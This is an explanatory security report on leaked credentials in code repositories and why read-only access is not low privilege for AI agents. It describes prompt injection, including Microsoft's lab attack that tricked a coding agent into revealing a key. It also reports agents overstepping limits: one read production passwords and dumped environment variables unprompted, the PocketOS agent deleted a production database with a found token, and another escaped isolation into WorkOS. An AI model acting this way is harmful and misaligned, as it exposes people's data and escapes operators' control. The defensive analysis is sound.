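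### How researchers count secrets

A count usually starts with a scanner, a program that searches text for strings that look like secrets. Scanners are best at recognising keys with a fixed format. Many services begin all their keys with the same few characters, and some add a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key, so a scanner can rule out invented keys. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report by GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, 55.4% of the secrets found in 2025 had a format that tied them to a particular service, up from 46.3% in 2024.

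A scanner misses such a key if it has no detector for the key's format. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, so part of the rise to 55.4% came from better detection rather than a change in what developers leaked. Scanners are weakest on new services. For example, GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025, while other tools' protection still lagged.

Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners look for randomness instead. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which gives the average information per character in bits:

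H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by its i-th distinct character. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0, "password" scores 2.75, and a string of sixteen characters with no repeats scores 4. A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 would catch the third string but miss the second, which someone may well be using as a password. It would also flag most Git commit IDs, which look random but don't grant access to anything.

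Scanners also check the text around a string, such as a setting named "password". GitGuardian uses a trained model to discard harmless strings and accepts that the model will sometimes discard a real secret that looks like a test value.

The last step is to check whether the secret works, usually by sending a harmless request, as Demir and colleagues did. Each service needs its own test, and GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270 services. It can't test 1.3 million of the secrets it has found for its business customers, and it rates 97,000 of those, about 7%, as critical or high risk.

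A failed test can mean that the owner revoked the key, that the service accepts it only from inside the company's network, or that the string was never a key. Private keys, which websites use to prove their identity, need a different method because there is often no service to test them against. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public records of website certificates and matched 4.5% of the keys to trusted certificates. About 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025.

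### Public code

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large study of secrets exposed on public GitHub. It covered almost six months of new commits and a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. It found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets appearing every day.

GitGuardian now searches each year's new public commits on GitHub for secrets. It found 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34% more than its revised total for 2024. GitGuardian (2025) originally counted 23.8 million for 2024. The company then improved its filter for false alarms and rescanned everything back to 2021, which reduced the 2024 total to about 21 million. Compared with the original figure, the increase would have been 20%. Rescanning was the right way to compare the two years, but a change of filter can move a year's total by more than two million.

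Most of the growth came from people publishing more code. Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, to 1.94 billion, and secrets per thousand commits fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8. Active developers rose by 33%, so secrets per developer hardly changed. Since 2021, however, secrets have grown faster than developers, by 152% compared with 98%.

About 5.6% of the public repositories that GitGuardian monitored in 2025 exposed at least one secret. A public repository picked at random probably exposes no secrets, but anyone can search all public repositories.

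### Private code

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, nearly six times the share in public ones. It attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they believe outsiders can't see their code. Some of the gap would probably exist even if everyone were equally careful, because most internal company code has to connect to databases and paid services, while public GitHub contains many small or abandoned projects that never connected to anything.

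GitGuardian sells the tool that finds these secrets, so it has a commercial reason to publish a high figure. Its internal sample comes from its customers, which could bias the figure in either direction. Customers may have signed up because they already knew they had a problem, or they may have fewer secrets than other companies because the tool has helped them clean up.

Apiiro (2022), another company that sells security software, detected over 45,000 secrets in more than 25,000 repositories belonging to organisations of different sizes. It reported eight times as many secrets in private repositories as in public ones, although its vice president of security research said the comparison was with earlier reports on public code. Secrets stayed in the code for an average of 90 days before someone dealt with them.

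Independent researchers can't easily check these figures because they would need each company's permission to look. The nearest substitute is private code that its owners left open by accident. In 2025 GitGuardian searched the internet for companies' own GitLab servers and Docker registries that anyone could access without signing in. (A Docker registry stores images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run.) GitGuardian found secrets in 12% of the GitLab repositories and 18% of the Docker images. It ran this scan too, but on the servers of whoever had misconfigured them rather than those of its customers.

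That 12% is about twice the public share, rather than six times. Neither number comes from a fair sample of private code. Companies that leave a server open are probably careless in other ways, while some of the projects on those servers may have been meant for the public. Private code does seem more likely to contain secrets than public code, by a factor of two to eight, but the 32.2% figure probably describes GitGuardian's customers better than companies in general.

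GitGuardian's breakdowns by type of secret are harder to interpret. Its 2025 release gives a figure of 18.84% for MongoDB credentials in public repositories, but also reports that only 4.6% of public repositories leaked any secret, so the 18.84% can't be a share of all public repositories. The release's much-quoted figure of 8.17% for AWS keys in private repositories probably isn't a share of all private repositories either.

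### How many of them work

The table compares six samples in which researchers tested whether the secrets they found still worked. The first comes from configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other services. The second comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malicious code that spread through npm packages and stole secrets from the machines that installed them. The fifth comes from files saved by the coding agent Claude Code, and Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports it. GitGuardian measured the first five samples. The sixth is Demir and colleagues' count of AWS keys on websites.

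| Where the secrets were | Secrets found | Worked when tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 | 9% |
| Machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 | 11% |
| GitLab servers left open | 57,000 | About 6,800 | 12% |
| Docker registries left open | 23,000 | About 3,500 | 15% |
| Claude Code's saved approvals on public GitHub | 31,088 | 5,343 | 17% |
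| AWS keys on websites | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |

Between about a tenth and a fifth of the secrets worked. These shares are minimums wherever the count includes secrets that could not be tested. Every candidate in the AWS sample was of a type the researchers could test, which may be one reason its share is the highest.

The share of secrets that still work also varies widely by type. On the open GitLab servers, 47% of the cloud keys worked, but only 4% of the credentials for databases and other data storage did, and 2% of the tokens for code-hosting services. In the Docker images, the shares were 60%, 32% and 40%, respectively. GitGuardian attributes the higher shares in images to their being closer to production. A program in an image needs a working key to run, while a repository also keeps keys from abandoned experiments. The low share for databases could also come from the test itself, since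 a database that accepts connections only from inside its company fails a test from outside even if the password is correct.

The Shai-Hulud 2 attack showed what someone with read access to a developer's machine would find. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and the caches of other tools, so deleting it from one file would have left the other copies. The working secrets included 581 personal GitHub tokens. Of the machines, 59% were build servers, which whole teams share.

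The report gives the share of machines holding more than ten secrets as about 30%, while GitGuardian's summary page gives 44%. The counts behind its chart support 44%, and roughly 30% held more than twenty. These machines aren't a random sample of developers' computers, because all of them had installed an infected package. But the malware didn't search everywhere, and GitGuardian expects a fuller search would have found more secrets.

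### How long they keep working

GitGuardian also retests secrets from old leaks. Of the secrets leaked in 2022 that its researchers confirmed were working when they found them, 64% still worked in January 2026, according to its press release (GitGuardian, 2026). One of its headlines reads as though the 64% applied to all secrets leaked that year.

Suppose a scanner finds 100 secrets and 12 of them work, the same rate as on the open GitLab servers. If 64% of those 12 still work four years later, that leaves about 8 of the original 100. Applying the headline's 64% to all 100 would give 64.

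The correct figure is still bad, because anyone could have copied those keys from a public website at any time in four years. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the same secrets still worked, so owners revoked or replaced only a small share of the remaining keys in 2025.

| Year GitGuardian found the working secret | Still worked in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
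| 2025 | 77% |

About a quarter of the 2025 secrets had stopped working by January 2026, but the share still working was only 13 points lower for the 2022 secrets. Most owners who revoke a leaked key seem to do so within months, and those who haven't by then seem to rarely do so later. This is only a rough reading, because the four yearly groups contain different keys from different services.

GitGuardian thinks teams leave old keys alone because they are afraid of breaking something. A key may be in several repositories, a build system and a supplier's settings, and nobody is sure which programs would fail without it. Some owners may also have decided that a key isn't worth dealing with. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets can do little harm, for example because they open only a test system.

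### What read access to ten repositories is worth

Suppose an administrator gives a contractor read access to ten internal repositories, and each independently has a 32.2% chance of containing a secret. The chance that none of them does is 0.678^10, or about 2%, so the contractor would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. This shows how risks that seem small for each repository add up, but the assumptions probably aren't true.

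Repositories in one company aren't independent, because the same people write them, with the same habits and rules about where keys go. If 5% of repositories contain a secret in half of companies and 59.4% do in the other half, the average is still 32.2%. But the chance that a contractor who can read ten repositories finds a secret is 70%, down from 98% if repositories were independent, because most contractors at the careful companies find nothing. If some companies had secrets in every repository and the others had none, the chance would be 32.2% however many repositories the contractor could read.

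The contractor also needs a secret that works, and the chance of finding one in the ten repositories depends on how many secrets each contains. If every repository with a secret had exactly one, and 12% of those worked, the chance would be 33%. On the open GitLab servers, repositories with any secrets had about seven on average. With seven in each, and the same 12% working, the chance rises to 88%.

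| Assumptions about the ten repositories | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 32.2% contain a secret, independently | 98% |
| 12% contain a secret, independently, as on the open GitLab servers | 72% |
| Half of companies at 5%, half at 59.4% | 70% |
| 32.2% contain one secret each, and 12% of secrets work | 33% (a working secret) |
| 32.2% contain seven secrets each, and 12% of secrets work | 88% (a working secret) |

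The last row is too high, because secrets don't stop working independently of each other either. A team that has revoked one old key has probably revoked the others. For ten repositories at a company like GitGuardian's customers, an administrator could reasonably start with an estimate between a third and nine in ten, then replace it by scanning those repositories.

These figures estimate the chance that the contractor finds some valid secret s, but not the size of P(s), the access that s grants.

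### Keys that open a lot and never expire

Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes a study by Hush Security that looks at scope and lifetime. Hush searched public GitHub for the configuration files of major coding agents and analysed about 82,000 of them. These files can contain slots for credentials, which developers can fill with the name of an environment variable or a reference to a secret store, but 12% of the slots contained the credential itself.

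Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials with a known expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. Types that are both broad and permanent by design made up 24% of the exposed credentials.

Hush didn't test any of the credentials, so some may no longer have worked. It appears to have judged scope and lifetime from the type of credential, so it couldn't see whether an owner had restricted a particular key. But Hush treats its totals as minimums, because GitHub's search covers only each repository's main branch and leaves out forks. More than half of the credentials (55%) had no format that identified a vendor, so a scanner that relies on known formats would probably have missed them.

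Hush also checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 files that contained credentials. In 243 files (about 3%), someone had deleted a secret from the current version but left it in the history.

These files contain so many static keys partly because the services involved use them for authentication. Astrix, another security company, examined more than 5,200 public repositories of MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to a service. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, as Heroku did to connect to GitHub. GitGuardian also found popular setup guides whose examples put the key in the file.

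A single exposed token can give access to much more than the project it came from. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026), a search of public images on the sharing service Docker Hub, describes a GitHub token that an open-source project had been including in its releases since January 2025. The token gave administrative access to 45 repositories.

### Commands that a coding agent saves

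Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs most shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent saves a rule in a settings file at the root of the repository, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

Some rules cover a pattern of commands, and others contain one exact command with everything the user or the agent typed into it. An invented file might look like this:

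```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(backup-tool --user app --password blue-kettle-47-example)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule, which allows any command that begins with "npm test", contains no secrets, but the second contains the database password. The user probably didn't think of approving the command as saving a password to a file.

Claude Code tries to keep this file out of Git by adding it to a list of ignored files in the developer's personal Git settings. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this list stays on one laptop and isn't shared with the project. So a colleague who clones the repository may not have the rule.

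In November 2026 Apiiro published the results of a search for these files on public GitHub. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, the search found 104,185 copies. Of these, 1,122 contained at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords. The search also found 23 AWS keys and 43 logins for public servers, some for the root account, which has full control of the server. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. When Apiiro added older versions of the files, shared settings and saved chat transcripts, the total rose to 2,539 secrets.

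Apiiro found secrets in only about 1% of the files, which may explain why an earlier study by UpGuard missed the problem. UpGuard analysed the permissions in 18,470 of these files and described the files as not containing credentials, but at Apiiro's rate about 200 of them would have.

Apiiro ran two popular open-source scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643. Only 300 files were flagged by both, and 215 by neither. Gitleaks therefore missed about half of the files, TruffleHog missed 43%, and the two together missed 19%. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for key formats, and a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line".

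Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, though one organisation it warned confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian tested the credentials it found, and 5,343 of the 31,088 worked when it detected them. It counted everything that developers had uploaded since January 2025, including files they later deleted, while Apiiro's main figure covers the files that were public in the first days of November. Apiiro's count is therefore closer to what a stranger would see today, and GitGuardian's is closer to the number of owners who need to replace a key.

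Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that developers must have created the exposed copies by hand and committed them, because the agent excludes the file when creating it. GitGuardian disagrees because, in about 3,000 cases that it checked, every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. Apiiro's data suggest that the agent was also often involved in the commit, since Claude co-authored commits that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. The disagreement is partly about different things, because an agent can write the rule on one machine and a person can commit the file from another. Cherny also said that his team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks.

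GitGuardian's monthly count fell 92%, from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian didn't know why and referred the question to Anthropic. Something evidently improved, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it was the agent, its users or GitHub's blocking of recognised keys.

The same files end up in published software. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, searched about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or about one in thirteen, which is several times Apiiro's rate. The sample is small, and package authors may be more likely than other developers to type a publishing token into a command. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov, who first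 noticed such files in npm packages, with prompting the search.

### Commits written with an AI assistant

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of public commits listing Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The number of commits listing Claude Code as a co-author grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

Its monthly figures don't fit that average, which is higher than even the August peak of 31 secrets per thousand commits, or 3.1%. The monthly figures imply an average well below that peak, because most of the commits came late in the year, when the rate was lowest. "About double" may be roughly right for the middle of 2025, when GitGuardian put the peak at 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits, but 3.2% is unreliable for the whole year.

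By December the rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, about the same as for people working without the agent. GitGuardian connects the fall with the release of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had already been falling since August. Commit size is another possible explanation. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as other people's, and a longer commit has more lines where a key could appear. By the end of the year the two were about the same length.

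The comparison covers only commits that carry the co-author label, which developers can remove. It also can't separate the agent's effect from that of its users, many of whom were new to programming. It is already old as evidence about AI assistants in late 2026. The falling rate in commits also doesn't capture leaks through saved-approval files, which peaked four months after the two rates had converged.

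### Leaks outside the company's own code

ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025) reports that Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading AI companies and found verified leaks at 65%. That figure probably covers only the companies that used GitHub, since 65% of 50 isn't a whole number. Many of the leaks were in deleted forks or in employees' own repositories. One company leaked secrets despite having no public repositories and only 14 listed members. Another company's leaked token gave access to about a thousand private AI models. In half the cases, Wiz either couldn't reach the owner or got no answer, which may help explain why leaked keys keep working for so long.

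Companies also leak secrets internally, in chat messages and support tickets. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, while 68% were only in code and 4% were in both. It rated 56.7% of the leaks outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those only in code. The rating is GitGuardian's own, but the difference is plausible because people paste passwords into chats when something important has broken and a colleague needs access quickly.

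In its 2025 report, GitGuardian said it found secrets in 2.4% of Slack channels and 6.1% of Jira tickets. If 6.1% is typical, an employee who can search a few hundred tickets can probably find secrets in some of them. Companies often let all their staff read the ticket system, and a contractor who needs to follow one project may get the same access.

Using a secret store doesn't necessarily prevent leaks. GitGuardian looked at 2,584 repositories whose developers used one and found that 5.1% had leaked a secret, compared with an average of 4.6% for public GitHub. The difference is too small to show that stores make leaks more likely, and projects that use a store probably have more secrets to leak. Some developers had fetched a secret from the store and then typed it into the code.

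## Why read access is not low privilege for an AI agent

Companies often give an AI agent read-only access as a precaution. GitLab, for example, lets its own AI assistant read its settings but not change them, so the assistant can explain to an administrator how to block leaking approval files but can't do it for them. This restriction prevents many accidents. But the agent's account is low privilege only if the worst anyone could do with it is small, and for many agents it isn't. The argument has five steps:

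1. What an agent may read often contains valid secrets.
2. The agent comes across those secrets or looks for them.
3. Reading a secret copies it into the agent's context, and often into logs and saved memory.
4. The agent, or someone steering it through text it reads, has a way to use the secret or send it out.
5. The service that receives the secret applies the secret's permissions instead of the agent's.

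An agent's reachable access includes every usable key it could read, including keys in files it never opens. How likely the agent is to find a key affects how often something goes wrong. Copies of a key can also expose it to other people, even if the agent never uses it.

### Secrets where agents work

Based on the counts in the previous section, an agent could realistically find a working secret in a handful of internal repositories. But those counts cover repositories in general, and an administrator chooses what a particular agent can read. An agent that answers questions about the staff handbook may never have access to a secret. The administrator can check by scanning the handbook, and if it contains no secrets, this argument against treating read access as low privilege doesn't apply to that agent.

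It is harder to call read access low privilege for coding agents, because they run on developers' laptops and build servers, where secrets tend to collect. Unless someone restricts it, a program that a developer starts can open the same files as the developer. Even after a team scans a repository and removes its secrets, an agent working there may still be able to read secrets in the developer's other projects and personal settings.

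Agents also bring secrets with them, because the software that runs an agent on a hosted model needs a credential for that model and usually one for each service the agent connects to. Sometimes a team directs the agent to a file of secrets. In 2026, the network-security company NordLayer found a project whose instructions told an AI coding assistant to take a GitLab access token from a settings file that also contained production passwords.

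### How agents find them

In late 2026, GitGuardian tested how an agent built for security testing finds secrets. It planted nine credentials in the configuration files, commit history and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. The agent had no secret scanner and searched with everyday developer commands. Some prompts told it to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

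The agent found eight of the nine secrets in every run where it investigated the repository, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. It also recovered an AWS key that someone had added in one commit and removed in the next. The model then declined to use what it had found.

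GitGuardian wrote and sponsored that article, which omits the number of runs and how often the agent failed to investigate. The choice of task is a bigger limitation, because anyone asked to assess a repository's security would look for keys. The test is therefore good evidence of how quickly and thoroughly an agent can search, but weak evidence of what an agent would do if asked to correct a spelling mistake.

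NordLayer's case is closer to everyday work. A quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole settings file in ten sessions over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*. Besides the production passwords, the file held a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

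The assistant later worked in a new copy of the project that didn't have the file. Instead of stopping, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Nobody had attacked the company or asked for those passwords. This is a single incident, reported by a company that sells the monitoring product used to detect it, so we can't tell from it how common such behaviour is. But the mechanism is ordinary, because an agent looking for one value will often open the whole file that contains it.

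### Whether training is enough

A well-trained model could see a secret and leave it alone, or tell the user about it. The model in GitGuardian's test declined to use the credentials. NordLayer's assistant acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them, but only after it had sent the file to an outside AI service ten times.

The agent at PocketOS, the car-rental software company, did use the token it had found, perhaps partly because the situation looked different to the model. Using a planted credential after a security assessment is plainly a further step in an attack, whereas the PocketOS agent was trying to fix a fault, and the token was a way to finish the job. A model that reliably refuses to steal credentials may still use one that seems meant for its task.

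Even a low rate of misuse adds up over many tasks. If an agent misuses a found key once in every thousand times it comes across one, and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a thousand occasions is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Both the rate and the thousand occasions are invented, and the occasions wouldn't really be independent, because a company's agents often run the same model with the same instructions on the same files. Better training is well worth doing because it reduces the rate, but an administrator still can't treat an agent with a low rate as though it lacked the access.

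*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) points out that CISA, the US standards agency NIST and the security research centre CERT already define insider threat by a person's access, not their intent. An honest employee with broad access can cause harm by accident or through negligence, and McDaniel argues that the same is true of an agent. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for this problem, but the definitions are official.

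### The copies that reading makes

At each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole context, including any files the agent has opened. When the model runs on its provider's servers, as it usually does, a password in one of those files leaves the developer's computer even if the agent never uses it.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent opens a settings file that contains a database password.

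| Step | What happens | Where there is a new copy of the password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the settings file to find the database's address | The context, which goes to the model's provider |
| 2 | The software saves the session | A transcript on the laptop |
| 3 | The agent runs a command that includes the password, and the developer approves it for future sessions | The saved-approval file |
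| 4 | The agent writes a note for the next session on how to run the test | A memory file |
| 5 | The developer commits the whole folder | The repository's history and every later clone |

Deleting the password from the settings file would leave all of these copies in place. Apiiro found real examples of most of them. Cybernews reports that developers had committed secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files, and handoff and deployment notes, as well as in the approval files. The secrets Apiiro found included a database company's own administrator-level cloud key and the owner's password for a database of medical records.

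An agent's live session can also leak secrets. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders connect to an agent and watch everything it did, including its messages, reasoning, commands and their output. Researchers who tried this in a test environment saw login details for live web applications in plain text while the agent did routine tasks. The organisation running the agent would have had no log of the outsider's connection.

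A copy of a secret gives no one new access when everyone who can read it could already read the original or already has all the permissions the key grants. A transcript on a laptop, for example, may be no more exposed than the settings file next to it. A provider may also be bound by contract to delete what it receives. But companies often give people access to logs and transcripts for other reasons. A manager may be able to open every agent session to check costs, and a support team may need the logs to investigate errors, though neither would normally have access to the production passwords.

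A password that an agent reads early in a session may still be in its context an hour later, when the agent opens a stranger's web page.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a model will read during its task, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need an account with the company, because writing a web page, an email or a comment that the agent will open can be enough.

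The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the material the agent reads as text in its context. Developers can label some of that text as untrusted and train the model to respect the label. This makes the attack harder, but it isn't a permission check. A storage service denies a request that no rule allows, however it is worded, while a model's response depends on the wording.

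An agent may be able to read both a company's private files and messages from strangers. A stranger's message can then direct how the agent uses its access to those files. This resembles the confused deputy at Tymshare, where a compiler used its own authority to carry out a user's request.

In June 2026, Microsoft published an example involving the version of Anthropic's Claude Code that runs inside GitHub's build system. This agent can review proposed changes or respond to problems that users report. On a public repository, anyone can submit such a report. The build system may hold keys, including the one the agent uses to call Anthropic's model.

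Anthropic had anticipated the danger for shell commands, which the software ran in an isolated environment with the keys removed, but the tool for reading files ran outside that environment. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers wrote a message that got the agent to read the key with this tool and reveal it. They disguised the request because they thought the model would probably refuse to print a key if asked directly. The disguise also got the key past GitHub's filter for hiding known types of credentials.

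Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it by 5 May by blocking the tool from the files involved. The test is evidence of a weakness, not of any theft. The read-only tool exposed the key, while the shell, which most reviewers would consider more dangerous, was better protected.

The researchers started looking after seeing people attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used AI tools from several companies. In one attempt, the instructions were hidden in a part of the message that browsers don't display. In another, someone got the AI assistant for a copy of a documentation project to propose a change containing malicious code, despite having no write access to that copy. Microsoft believes the person was testing which messages worked.

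Prompt injection can also do damage without exposing a key. GitGuardian describes an incident called GitLost, in which the attacker manipulated an agent into using the repository access it already had. Replacing keys would not have stopped this, because the agent acted under its own identity. Administrators need to consider what an agent's own permissions allow as well as what it could do with the keys it finds.

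### An agent that cannot send anything

An agent with no network connection and no tool that changes anything can't use a key to sign in anywhere, so it has exactly the access its administrators granted. Read access is low privilege for such an agent, which is the best reason to run agents this way.

However, administrators can easily overestimate how closed an environment is. An agent that may only fetch web pages can still send information out, because it chooses the address it requests and whoever runs the website can see that address. Microsoft listed web access among the ways an attacker could have received the key in its test, along with a comment on GitHub and, in some setups, the build system's public log.

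Secrets can also leak through the agent's answers. An employee might ask a sealed agent to explain how an application connects to its database, then paste the answer into a page that the whole company can read. If the answer quotes the settings file, the page now contains the database password. An outsider could also use prompt injection to get the agent to include a key in a summary that the company plans to publish. In both cases, someone who reads the answer can use the secret even though the agent can't.

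An agent in a sealed environment can leak a key by saving it to memory if an agent with web access later reads the same notes. Most sealed agents also send their context to a hosted model, so the provider receives whatever they read. A company that can't accept this has to run the model on its own computers.

Isolation can also fail. In 2026, a security researcher was running an agent through cybersecurity tests when it left its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* quotes WorkOS saying the agent's "interaction with WorkOS was unintended". The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers. The researcher deleted the customer data the agent had obtained.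 An agent summarising documents is less likely to test its limits than one told to attack systems, but a mistake in the network settings would leave both with the same network connection.

### Two cases in which an agent used a found key

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft reported in *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* that attackers had used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to prove their identity to Microsoft's sign-in service. According to the report, the agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the organisations that owned them.

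In one case, an agent found a working secret in public code, signed in as the application it belonged to, and began taking data from the organisation's Azure Key Vault five minutes after starting its search. Some of its requests to the vault failed at first, but it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security.

At the start, the agent needed only to read public GitHub, which anyone can do. The application's secret then let it read the vault, which held more secrets. An access review of the organisation would have listed neither the agent nor the people running it.

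According to Infobae, the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. A few days later, the FBI said in an alert that some attacks with the same tool had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Even three hours gives owners little time to revoke a key.

The attackers had told the agents to find and use secrets, so the case doesn't show whether an agent with an innocent task would do the same. The PocketOS deletion is better evidence of that. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, dated 24 April 2026, says that a coding agent in the editor Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume contained the production database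 and its recent backups.

The token that PocketOS created to manage web domains worked for all of Railway's API, including volume deletion, which took nine seconds. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane said Railway gave no warning of the token's broad access when PocketOS created it, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if the company had known.

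At first, the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, and the company lost reservations and customer sign-ups that its clients needed that weekend. Railway later restored the data from its own off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than first reported.

Some of the story relies on the agent's own written explanation, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises readers to be skeptical of the details. A model asked why it did something can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. The deletion of the volume is much more certain than the agent's reason for it, because Railway had to restore the data.

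PocketOS's agent could run commands and send requests to other services as well as read files. Nobody had granted it permission to delete the production volume, but it got that permission from a token in a file. An agent that could only read the company's files and send web requests might have done the same damage with the same token.

A token actually limited to web domains would have stopped the agent at that point, so the case is often described, fairly, as a failure by Railway. But an administrator deciding what an agent may read usually doesn't know what every key in those files permits, and PocketOS was wrong about its own token. Hush also found that broad keys are common in coding agents' configuration files.

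### Three readers with the same permissions

Suppose a company gives three accounts the same read-only access to all its repositories: one for a human auditor, one for an agent in a sealed environment and one for an agent with web access. One repository contains a working key to the customer database, which accepts connections from anywhere. An access review would list the three accounts identically.

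| | Human auditor | Sealed agent | Agent with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to find the key | Only if the audit leads to that file or the auditor runs a scanner | Yes, if it searches widely | Yes, if it searches widely |
| New copies of the key | Notes and any clone of the repository | Context, transcripts and answers | Context, transcripts, answers and anything it sends out |
| Can use the key | Yes | No, while the seal holds | Yes |
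| A stranger can steer the reader | Yes, by deceiving the auditor | Yes, but can affect only the answer and saved notes | Yes, through any page the agent opens |
| Reachable access | The repositories and the customer database | The repositories | The repositories and the customer database |

The auditor can reach as much as the agent with web access can, so read-only access to these repositories was never low privilege, even before the company had any agents. Companies have mostly relied on auditors not to look for keys, not to use any they find, and to report them. That is reasonable to expect of someone who has signed a contract and could lose their job or face prosecution.

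Some of this restraint comes from human limitations. An auditor who spent one minute on each of 5,000 commits would need more than two working weeks to read them all. An auditor can also remember a warning, and would probably not open a settings file nine more times after learning that it contained production passwords. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, told TechRadar that agents don't keep rules from one session to the next and sometimes break specific instructions.

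People can be manipulated too, as the Storm-2949 attack showed. But an attacker has to deceive each employee separately, and a suspicious employee can warn the others. One malicious page can affect every agent that reads it, and agents running the same model are likely to respond similarly.

The strong form of the conclusion doesn't hold for the sealed agent, because it can't reach the customer database. It is fair to call its account low privilege if the isolation works, its answers go only to people who may already read the repositories, and nobody else can read its transcripts and notes. If either of the last two conditions fails, the agent can still disclose the key to someone who can use it.

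Read access is not low privilege for an agent that can also browse the web. Under the "Rule of Two" that Microsoft recommends for agents in build systems, an agent should never be able to do all three of these things at once: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or secrets, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that can open any website processes untrusted input, because strangers write web pages, and communicates with the outside, because its requests go to those strangers' servers. If the repositories it reads contain a working key, it also has access to secrets, whether or not the administrator knows about the key.

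The rule helps against outsiders, but it isn't enough for agents that make mistakes on their own. No report of the PocketOS incident mentions malicious input. An agent with access to a token and a tool that can make changes complies with the rule as long as it reads only trusted material, but it could still delete a database.

Most agents have some network access, but not to the whole web. A company may let its agent contact only a short list of approved sites, which is much safer than open web access. To protect secrets, the list has to leave out every service that would accept a key the agent finds and every site where the agent could post text publicly. GitHub is on many such lists because coding agents need it, but it accepts GitHub tokens, and anyone can read a comment on a public repository.

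## Ways to make a readable secret useless

Besides limiting which sites an agent may contact, administrators can secure the keys themselves. A key extends a reader's access only if it exists, the reader can see its value, it works from where the reader is, and nobody has revoked it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the extra access.

### Signing in without a stored key

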